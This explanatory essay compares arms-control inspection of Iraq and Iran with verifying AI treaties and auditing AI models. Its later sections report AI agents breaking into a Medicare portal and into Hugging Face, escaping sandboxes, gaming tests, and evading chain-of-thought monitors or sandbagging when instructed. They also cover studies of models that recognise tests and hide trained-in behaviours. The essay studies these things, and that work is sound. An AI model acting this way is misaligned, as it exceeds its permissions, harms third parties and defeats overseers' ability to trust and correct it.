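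*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws a harsher lesson from the treaty banning germ weapons, which has no inspectors. The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), also led by Wasil, describes ten ways to check compliance with an AI treaty, each with a precedent and an example of how to evade it. Some, such as satellites, need little or no help from the suspected country. Others need its permission, as most inspections in Iran did, or special rules about hardware.

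Later proposals divide inspectors' tasks much as the IAEA does. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that inspectors confirm that developers have described their declared work accurately, that known data centres are not doing undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres.

The proposed methods for inspecting known data centres closely copy older weapons inspection methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that both sides install inspectors' cameras inside and watch the gates for chips going in or out, as American and Soviet inspectors watched missile factories. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests checking randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering. Inspectors could use the IAEA's sampling formula to calculate how many to check.

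Baker and colleagues also propose a version of the material balance. Inspectors would use power meters and other sensors to estimate how much computing a data centre had done, then subtract the computing needed for the jobs its operator declared. They could rerun parts of those jobs to see whether the results matched.

This balance would have the same weakness as the one for plutonium. Suppose a centre has 10,000 H100s, an AI chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022, and each does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. In a year they could do about 1.3 × 10^26 operations. Even if inspectors could measure this to within one per cent, the error could hide 1.3 × 10^24 operations. That is more than the 10^24 at which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would ban a training run. To stay within the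 error, a cheat would have to spread the run thinly over the year, which would be slow and awkward.

Under the draft treaty, if inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing, the operator must switch them off, and inspectors confirm that they stay off. An operator can easily show that a declared chip has no power, which avoids the problem Iraq faced when it could not prove that it no longer had anthrax.

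Hidden data centres have received less attention. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found that they focus more on keeping monitored chips under control than on finding unmonitored ones. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record all the data entering and leaving a data centre, but excludes undeclared computing from its scope. The IAEA had the same bias towards declared sites before 1991, and Iraq exploited it at Tuwaitha.

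Several proposals include short-notice inspections of suspect sites. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites the treaty banning chemical weapons, under which any member can demand such an inspection and the inspected country cannot refuse. No member has ever demanded one. A brief from Uppsala University (2026) says that such rights go unused when a great power backs the violator, and suggests that unusual data on power grids or chip exports should trigger an inspection automatically. Governments would then not have to make an accusation, but a country could still physically block the inspectors.

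### Chips compared with uranium

AI chips are scarce and hard to make, and inspectors can count them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research institute, that put the number of advanced AI chips worldwide at 20.2 million. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. The size of that gap would limit how large a secret stock could be, but, as with Iraq's anthrax, a gap in the records would not show that one exists.

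The supply chain for AI chips is much narrower than the one Iraq used, which included more than 200 foreign companies. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for such chips today. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search only for older chips that owners hadn't declared when the treaty began. An AI treaty might be most vulnerable when it took effect, because inspectors would be relying on owners' first declarations, and Iraq's first declaration was false.

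Large data centres also use a great deal of electricity and have to get rid of the heat:

| Size, in H100s or their equivalent | Power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

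One researcher's program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their detection limit of about 10,000 chips depends on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also assume that nobody is trying to hide the data centre. If someone is, they say, inspectors cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

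Iraq's calutron plant at Tarmiya suggests that they are right to be cautious. Analysts missed its power supply, which Tucker put at 150 MW, enough for about 150,000 H100s. But most of the plant was not yet running, and a data centre working at full power would have to release heat, which could make it easier to detect.

Chips are harder to police than uranium in other ways. Uranium enriched to 90 per cent has few civilian uses, while the same chip can run a chatbot or a banned training job. It can then return to permitted work, with no residue for inspectors to swab. Inspectors can also remove hidden uranium when they find it, but a trained model is a file, and its makers can keep copies in other countries. Daley warns in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that if inspectors discover a banned run only after someone has copied the model, their discovery provides information but comes too late to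 serve as a warning.

Research on better training methods is even harder to detect. An analysis cited by Scher found that developers had worked out about half of the innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100 chips. He calls clusters of that size "effectively undetectable". Training the largest models takes a large facility, as enriching uranium does, but much of the research can be done in a small one, as growing anthrax can.

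### A threshold that shrinks

The IAEA's significant quantity, roughly the amount of nuclear material needed to make a bomb, depends mainly on physics and changes little. An AI treaty would probably set its threshold in training operations, but better algorithms steadily reduce the number needed for a given result. If algorithms improve by a factor of g each year, matching a model that takes C operations to train today will take C/g^t operations after t years.

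Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^26 operations, and better algorithms cut the operations needed to train a given model to a third each year. Two years later, a developer can match a banned model with 10^26/9, or about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, well below the limit. At the speed assumed earlier, finishing the original run in 90 days takes about 32,000 H100s, while the later run takes about 3,600. Satellites usually reveal a data centre big enough for the original run, but they may well miss one built for the later run.

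The threefold rate is close to an estimate that Ho and colleagues published in 2024. They found that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, but the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from five to 14 months. The range makes a large difference after two years:

| Computing needed halves every | Yearly improvement | Operations needed after two years | H100s for a 90-day run |
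|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 3.0 × 10^25 | 9,800 |
| 7.6 months | 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 3.6 × 10^24 | 1,150 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, the data centre is about as small as satellites can reliably detect. The estimate has other weaknesses. It is based on models from 2012 to 2023 and on how well they predict text, which is only a rough guide to whether a model is dangerous. Scher also cites work from 2025 which found that several of the most important improvements bring different benefits at small and large scales, so a single yearly rate may be misleading for a small hidden cluster.

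Governments could lower the threshold each year, but they would then have more places to inspect. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals with firm limits, and their starting points already range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. If the computation needed for the same result fell to a third each year, a developer could match a run of 10^27 with one of 10^24 in a little over six years. The draft treaty would slow this fall by restricting research as well, but inspectors are less able to see research than any other activity.

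How much the decline matters depends on what governments fear. Governments that want to stop a rival from getting ahead may not worry much about a hidden training run that matches a two-year-old model. But if a model of that strength is dangerous in anyone's hands, cheaper training does not make it less dangerous.

### Whistleblowers and defectors

Satellites are of little use for finding a small cluster, so inspectors would depend heavily on people who know about it. Scher estimates that at most tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence as three of their six layers of checks. They say that whistleblower programmes are ready to use, but that their value is uncertain because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

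A secret project that employs many people will not necessarily leak. Iraq's nuclear programme employed about 27,000 people, yet inspectors learned what its Tarmiya site was for only when an employee defected. Iraqis who talked risked their lives. An American or European AI company would probably find a big secret harder to keep, because its employees would risk only their careers and shares by talking, and they change employers often.

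Paying informants could help, but it could also attract fabricators like Curveball. Scher bases the idea on the American financial regulator's programme, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Whistleblowers receive 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected, so they earn nothing unless the case succeeds. Curveball, by contrast, received permission to stay in Germany before anyone had established whether his story was true. Scher also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families, which would need similar safeguards.

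Some AI whistleblowers now have legal protection. Since January 2026, a California law has barred developers of the largest models from punishing staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities. The biggest developers must also give these staff a way to report anonymously within the company. Since August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The whistleblower law protects contractors and former staff as well as employees.

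Whistleblower laws help most against companies. A government secretly breaking a treaty would be unlikely to protect the person who revealed it, and could treat the disclosure as espionage. Like UNSCOM's sources, informants would then need a way out of the country and someone outside who could check their account.

### What outsiders may check today

No international inspectorate for AI exists, so outside checks depend on regional and state laws and on what companies allow:

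| Arrangement | What it gives outsiders | Force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforceable against makers of general-purpose models since August 2026 | The European Commission can demand documents and test models, with access to source code if necessary | Binding; fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California law, since January 2026 | Published safety plans, and reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Binding; penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
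| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours | Binding |
| Pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI, September 2026 | Outside evaluators working inside the companies | Voluntary |

The Commission's powers are the strongest of these. It can appoint independent experts to test a model for it, though some models can detect when they are being tested. The Act's rules on such models provide for access through software but do not mention surprise visits to data centres. The Act also excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover the government projects that would most worry an arms inspector.

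California's law requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but it does not require them to hire any. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure in the example above. A state department must review the law's definitions every year.

The two companies' pledges could give outsiders a closer view than either law. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Nuclear power provides a precedent. Scher notes that the American regulator has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear plant since 1978. Those inspectors have legal authority, whereas a company can end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient, as Iran did with the Additional Protocol.

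### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows how much outsiders still depend on the inspected party's own account. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, OpenAI was running an internal test in which an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, researched public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It read parts of internal program files and wrote a small test file on the server.

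The government did not notice when an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare web portal. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that in July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI began searching its records for other misbehaviour. The review covered billions of agent runs, and by 12 August OpenAI's security team had documented the breach.

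OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox for reporting security flaws. Staff opened the email the following afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the delay and how OpenAI notified the government unacceptable. He also said that investigators would ask why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

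OpenAI did look for the breach and report it, which Iraq rarely did until inspectors had evidence. But for almost eight of the roughly twelve weeks before the email, the company apparently did not know about the breach either. A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would not have shortened those eight weeks, but it could have shortened the last four if the law covered this kind of incident. California's definition mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so the Medicare breach would probably not have counted.

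Australia could examine its own server to test OpenAI's statement that the agent had seen no patient records, but it had no similar way to check the billions of other runs. An evaluator inside OpenAI with access to the logs might have found the breach sooner, or might have confirmed that there were no other breaches. The Australian government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

### Whether such checks could work

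*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed case that governments could verify an AI treaty. It concluded that nobody could yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but that a few years of serious work would probably make it possible. Its assumptions were pessimistic, including that developers could spread training across many small data centres and that algorithms would improve quickly.

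Harack and colleagues describe a method meant to let a country prove what its chips did without handing over its secrets. Equipment in the data centre calculates a short code from the data passing through it and gives the code to the other side. The code reveals nothing useful about the data, but it will no longer match if anyone changes the data. Later, the country takes the data to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard. A program there checks that the data match the code and tests whether the work broke the rules, and only the answer leaves the building. The researchers think engineers could design and install monitoring devices outside the chips within months, while new features inside the chips would take years.

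Much of this equipment does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues warn that a determined state could probably get round the technical layers until researchers solve a list of open problems. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper of June 2026, proposes a system that engineers could quickly fit to existing data centres. This would help if governments reached an agreement before the more ambitious equipment was ready.

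The sceptics' objections are mostly about finding computing clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that inspectors could find every hidden cluster, and Scher doubts that anyone could find the small ones used for research. Iraq and Iran give some support to both sides. Inspectors with good access learned a great deal at sites they knew about, but an exile group exposed Iran's secret enrichment site at Natanz, and foreign intelligence agencies exposed the one at Fordow.

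Inspectors would have less time to detect cheating on AI than they had with nuclear weapons. Tarmiya and Fordow stayed hidden for years, but outsiders still found both before either had made enough material for a bomb. A training run can be over in 90 days. Inspectors would have some extra time if the cheat first had to collect chips and build a data centre, but not if it secretly used an existing one.

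Daley objects on political grounds that inspections reassure one side but also expose the other's secrets, so each improvement in monitoring can make the inspected country less willing to allow it. No instrument can determine how much remaining doubt is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests and the United States asked for seven, but neither based its number on a calculation of what inspectors needed. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that required inspectors.

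Governments could make a similar compromise on AI with a treaty that covers large data centres but not small clusters or research. They could probably verify such a treaty years sooner than a complete one. But as algorithms improved, developers could use small clusters for more and more of the work the treaty was meant to prevent.

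## When the AI system itself may be concealing

Inspectors who catch a company hiding a training run can demand its records and question its staff, but they may still not learn what the finished model will do. If a model behaves well in tests but differently in use, its developers can report the test results honestly and still be wrong about how it will behave.

One objection to regulating AI with audits, licences and incident reports is that the system itself may be concealing something. Regulators developed these tools to catch mistakes, such as a weak aircraft part, which cannot tell when it is being inspected. A very capable AI system with aims of its own might be able to tell, so it could pass the audit, keep its licence and stay out of the incident reports.

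One reply is that weapons inspection is an institution built for an opponent. UNSCOM's powers allowed for the likelihood that Iraq would lie, and its inspectors still uncovered large secret programmes. How much comfort this gives depends on how well each part of an inspection carries over:

| Part of an inspection | In Iraq and Iran | With an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The government's account of its sites and materials | What the model reports about itself |
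| Surprise visit | Arriving before anyone can clean up | Tests that the model cannot tell from real use |
| Samples | Uranium particles and chemical residues | The model's written reasoning, internal activity and logs |
| Informants | Defectors and exiles | The developer's staff |
| Penalties | Sanctions and force | Retraining, restriction or withdrawal |

A model can behave differently under test without intending to. Developers train models by rewarding outputs that score well, so training will strengthen this behavior if it raises the score.

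### Asking the model about itself

A model's declaration is the answer it gives when someone asks how it behaves and why. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) showed in *AuditBench* that such an answer can be very unreliable. They trained copies of Llama 3.3, Meta's open model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties. They used two methods to implant each behaviour and two to train the model not to admit it, which produced 56 versions.

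Before they were trained not to confess, the models often described their hidden behaviour when asked. Afterwards they did so far less often, but they still showed the behaviour. Iraqi officials had to work to keep a false story consistent, whereas a developer could accidentally train a model to make false declarations by rewarding it for reassuring answers.

The researchers then had an AI auditor, a small model made by Anthropic, investigate each version. It questioned the target and made ten guesses, succeeding if one was right. With conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The most useful extra tool had another model write a wide variety of prompts for the target, which raised the figure to 58 per cent. Results also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time with the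 easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent with the hardest.

These figures are generous to the auditor because they count it as right if one of its ten accusations was true, a standard UNSCOM could not have used. Every model in the set also had a planted behaviour, so the success rates do not measure how often the auditor would wrongly accuse a model without one. A stronger auditor might do better, and the researchers expect more work on the tools to improve the results.

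Sheshadri and colleagues recount a 2025 exercise in which Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores by unintended means and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams of human auditors examined the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. This shows that an audit can expose a concealed objective, but one model and four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and the organisers could not repeat the exercise with people who had learned the answer. In another exercise that year, auditors who could only send prompts and read the replies could not identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

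### Tests that look like real use

An inspector in Iraq had to reach a building before anyone could empty it. Similarly, an AI tester needs a test that the model does not recognise as one. Researchers call such recognition "evaluation awareness". OpenAI has acknowledged that this awareness has already influenced the results of tests meant to show whether models behave as intended.

In December 2026 OpenAI reported that each generation of its models detects tests more easily than the last, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). A test that worked on one generation may therefore not work on the next. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly American levels within a few months.

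Developers usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which this count wrongly suggested that awareness was falling. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compared two versions of Anthropic's model Claude. Opus 4.5 spontaneously mentioned being tested in 11 per cent of cases, and its successor, Opus 4.6, in only 2.3 per cent. But when the institute asked the models afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 per cent of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent.

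If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, recognition hides misconduct much as leaks about inspections did in Iraq. Let m be the rate of misconduct in real use and a the share of tests that the model recognises. The rate that testers observe is then:

(1 − a) × m

Suppose testers see misconduct in 1 per cent of tests, and the model behaves well whenever it recognises that it is being tested. The true rate of misconduct is 2 per cent if the model recognises half of the tests, and 20 per cent if it recognises 95 per cent of them. Testers therefore need a good estimate of the share of tests the model recognises, and for Opus 4.6 the two methods would put it at 2.3 or 45.5 per cent.

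Some evidence suggests that models behave better when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) described a quick experiment with a version of Claude released that November. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs in an environment that tempted it to. When the author added a line telling it that the environment was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected the previous version, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 per cent. The author called the work very tentative, and had chosen the line because it seemed most likely to reveal a difference.

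Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes a broader experiment, in which researchers in India tested ten models. The models had to choose between following a rule and acting on a value such as sympathy. They followed the rule more often when told that someone might monitor their answers than when told that nobody would. The average gap ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points across the models. The researchers worded the rule differently for each value, so they could not fully separate the effect of the value from the effect of the wording.

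Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. OpenAI's December post drew on a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared whether six models respected warnings in a test and in roughly similar cases from real programming work. All six mentioned being tested far more often in the test, yet they did worse there, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, so the formula above would have got even the direction of the error wrong. Models succeeded in 61.3 per cent of attempts when they correctly guessed what the test measured, but in only 22.8 per cent when they guessed that it measured resistance to malicious instructions, which called for the opposite response.

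Anthropic's reports on its newest models leave it unclear whether the problem is getting better or worse. In one test, models ran in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a model away from other systems. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent versions of Claude to say it suspected a test, and Anthropic said this made its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

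Anthropic also used instruments that read the model's internal activity, and judged that awareness of a test had influenced a real choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts. The figure for three earlier models was between 32 and 36 per cent. On LessWrong, cheema (2026) objected in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic had given little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, because without such an estimate readers cannot tell whether to adjust the test results up or down.

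Testers can avoid some of these problems by watching real use, as UNSCOM did with cameras in Iraqi factories. OpenAI now monitors its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, for misconduct whenever customers have it use software tools. This shows how the model behaves in real use, but any harm it causes there is real too.

### Reasoning that inspectors can read

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Other AI systems can monitor these steps for signs of misconduct. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from competing AI companies and several other organisations, called such monitoring a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety.

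By September 2026 that opportunity had narrowed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its new model Astra, acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed.

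OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. It also stressed that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. The tests therefore show what Astra can do when instructed, but don't establish how it tends to behave unprompted. OpenAI's chief scientist was still "deeply worried" by the trend, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Fortune (2026) reported that outside experts feared Astra's design would encourage other companies to build models whose reasoning nobody could read at all.

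A model's written reasoning is more like a worker's notebook than a swab sample. A swab picks up uranium particles that the work itself left behind, and a government cannot choose which isotopes they contain. A notebook may be candid, but its owner can learn to leave things out, and training can teach a model to do the same.

The numbers inside a model as it works are a closer equivalent to physical traces. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes simple detectors trained on these numbers in six models. In every model, the best detector scored above 0.7 at telling test prompts from real-use prompts. A score of 0.7 means that, given one prompt of each kind, the detector picks out the test prompt 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

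Donnelly and colleagues tried the harder task of establishing whether a model had treated a particular prompt as a test. So that they could check their results against a known answer, they trained an open Chinese model on about 164,000 invented documents to add a § sign to its reply whenever it recognised a test. They also trained it not to mention tests in its reasoning. They then tried ten simple detectors, 22 versions of a method that translates the model's internal activity into words, and an AI system that answers questions about that activity. None reliably identified the replies with the sign.

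The sign may explain part of this failure. When the researchers told the model that it was being tested, it added the sign to 94 per cent of its replies to one set of harmful requests, but to fewer than 1 per cent of its replies on one set of agent tasks. But the experiment was easy in other ways, because the model relied on obvious clues. Inspectors therefore cannot yet trust a reading of a model's internal activity as much as a laboratory's analysis of a uranium particle.

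### Who noticed the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The AI agents taking the test were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead they exchanged messages, got online and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July.

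The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), except the date of the June alert, which comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team | It saw an agent using the message board and agents going online without permission |
| 27 June | OpenAI's security monitoring | Staff traced an alert to the agents but decided not to stop the test |
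| 4–8 July | OpenAI's security team | It responded to an outage that the agents had caused and rebuilt the affected system; testing resumed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | It disclosed a break-in that it had detected and contained |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security monitoring | A new alert led to an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI | It connected its agents to the break-in, and said so publicly the next day |

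Hugging Face found the break-in with an AI system that sorts security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company did not know which model was behind the attack. The company had more than 17,000 recorded actions to analyse, and the commercial AI models it tried first blocked its requests because their safety filters could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. It switched to an open model on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours.

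According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked for the stolen credentials to be cancelled and found that they already had been. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. This was true of the activity on OpenAI's own network, but its alert of 19 July came three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in publicly.

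Informants are useful only if someone acts on what they report. The OpenAI employees who noticed the agents' behaviour in May were like well-placed informants, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand its significance. Some agents also refused to join in, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data, but OpenAI's post does not mention any that alerted a person. Copies of one model share the same training, so even a hundred matching reports from them might be worth little more than one, as with Curveball's reports, which all came from one man.

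The intrusion is weak evidence that a model can defeat a determined inspector because, as at Tuwaitha, the misconduct took place where nobody was checking closely. Many of the agents described what they were doing in their written reasoning, but OpenAI had not switched on its reasoning monitors for these tests. It says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The monitors it had in July might have caught less, since OpenAI has used the incident to improve its monitoring.

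Two people from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days investigating at OpenAI, on the company's terms. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted in the text. But according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. This excluded the warnings of May and June and the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

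METR has since asked for much wider powers for investigators, including the ability to run the models involved and examine their training data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

### Retraining and withdrawal

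OpenAI could restrict its model without the approval of an outside body like the Security Council. It deactivated the unreleased model that had driven most of the attack, encrypted it and barred researchers from using it. Under a new rule, staff who receive one of the most serious alerts must pause the flagged activity within 30 minutes unless they can show that the alert is false.

Withdrawing a model stops that model, but it may not deter the next one. The condition for deterrence in an inspection game assumes that the inspected party weighs possible gains against possible losses. Some models produce such reasoning. In the Indian experiment, the models whose behaviour changed most when they were told about monitoring often cited the prospect of retraining as a reason to follow the rule. Such a threat produces good behaviour only under observation, as inspectors often found in Iraq.

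Retraining can change how a model behaves, but it can also reinforce unwanted behaviour. OpenAI's investigation found that during one training run, agents increasingly probed their surroundings when their tools failed and sometimes earned rewards for it. The company is now expanding training that rewards models for pointing out a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Iraq, facing the cheater's dilemma, had no such incentive to be honest.

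Success in this training is hard to measure. OpenAI built a test based on the incident, in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI reports that Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48 per cent of cases and Astra in none. Astra may stay within its limits much more reliably, or, because OpenAI was training its new models against the same kinds of behaviour, it may have learned to handle situations like this one without improving as much elsewhere. A test that OpenAI had not used to guide training would be better evidence.

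### What favours each side

Inspectors can copy a model and run it repeatedly under controlled conditions. They can also change one line of the prompt and see what difference it makes, which nobody could do with Iraq. If n independent tests reveal no misconduct, the true rate is unlikely to be much above 3/n, because at that rate the chance of seeing none would be (1 − 3/n)^n, or about 5 per cent. A thousand clean tests therefore suggest a rate below 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a model that carries out a million tasks a day could still misbehave 3,000 times a day. The calculation also fails if the model can distinguish tests from real use.

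Inspectors can also record everything that happens inside a model, although they cannot yet interpret much of it. A model has no sovereignty, so it cannot legally turn inspectors away or expel them, but its developer can unless a law gives inspectors access.

A model, however, needs no scarce material to misbehave. Iraq needed thousands of workers and 50-tonne magnets to enrich uranium, while a model can misbehave on the same computers it uses for honest work. Agents also act quickly. Greenblatt reports that OpenAI's agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. A 30-minute deadline for responding to an alert is demanding for staff, but an agent can take many actions in that time.

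A model's skill may eventually be a bigger problem for inspectors than its speed. UNSCOM's experts usually understood centrifuges and fermenters as well as their Iraqi hosts did. If models become better than any human expert at breaking into computers, inspectors will have to check them with other AI systems, which could have the same faults. Models may also learn from inspections faster than Iraq did. Iraqi officials took years to work out UNSCOM's habits, but a developer who trains a model on the tests it has failed may be teaching it to recognise those tests.

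For now, inspectors with full access probably have the advantage, because much of what models do still appears in their reasoning and logs. That advantage depends on someone reading these records, and it is shrinking as the reasoning reveals less.

### Accusing a model on ambiguous signs

Before the 2003 invasion, governments mistook gaps in Iraq's records and its odd behaviour for proof that it had weapons. AI testers may be tempted to read ambiguous evidence the same way. A model that stops mentioning tests may no longer recognise them, or may still recognise them without mentioning it. A perfect score may reflect good conduct or a learned response to tests. If testers treat bad results as proof of danger and good results as proof of concealment, no result can change their minds, just as no search of Iraq could have disproved the belief that its weapons were perfectly hidden.

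A confession may not settle the matter either. Sheshadri and colleagues adjusted the internal activity of their models to try to make them more honest. The adjusted models often admitted to faults they did not have. The AI auditor followed these false leads, and its success rate fell from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent. Testers should therefore look for independent evidence of any fault a model admits to, as UNSCOM had to do with Hussein Kamel's statements.

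As with Iraq's missing records, the significance of a suspicious sign depends on how likely it would be if the model were innocent. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that a model can fail a safety test because it has mistaken the test for a different one. Testers can check for this by rewording the test and running it again. The LessWrong experimenter also became more cautious after a reader's comment, and withdrew a title describing the model as "Very, Very Paranoid".

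How much evidence a developer needs should depend on what it plans to do. The 2003 error about Iraq's weapons contributed to a war, but a developer that pauses a model by mistake loses time and money and can start it again. OpenAI's 30-minute rule requires its staff to show that an alert is false, a burden of proof much like the one Iraq could not meet. That burden is more reasonable for OpenAI's staff because they have logs to consult and, if they fail, the model is only paused.

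Retraining on weak evidence is riskier, because developers who train away a suspicious sign without finding its cause may leave the problem in place and make it harder to detect. This happened when the researchers trained the AuditBench models not to confess.

Developers can also report greater concern without accusing a model of anything. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the recent incidents and did not claim to have found a hidden aim.
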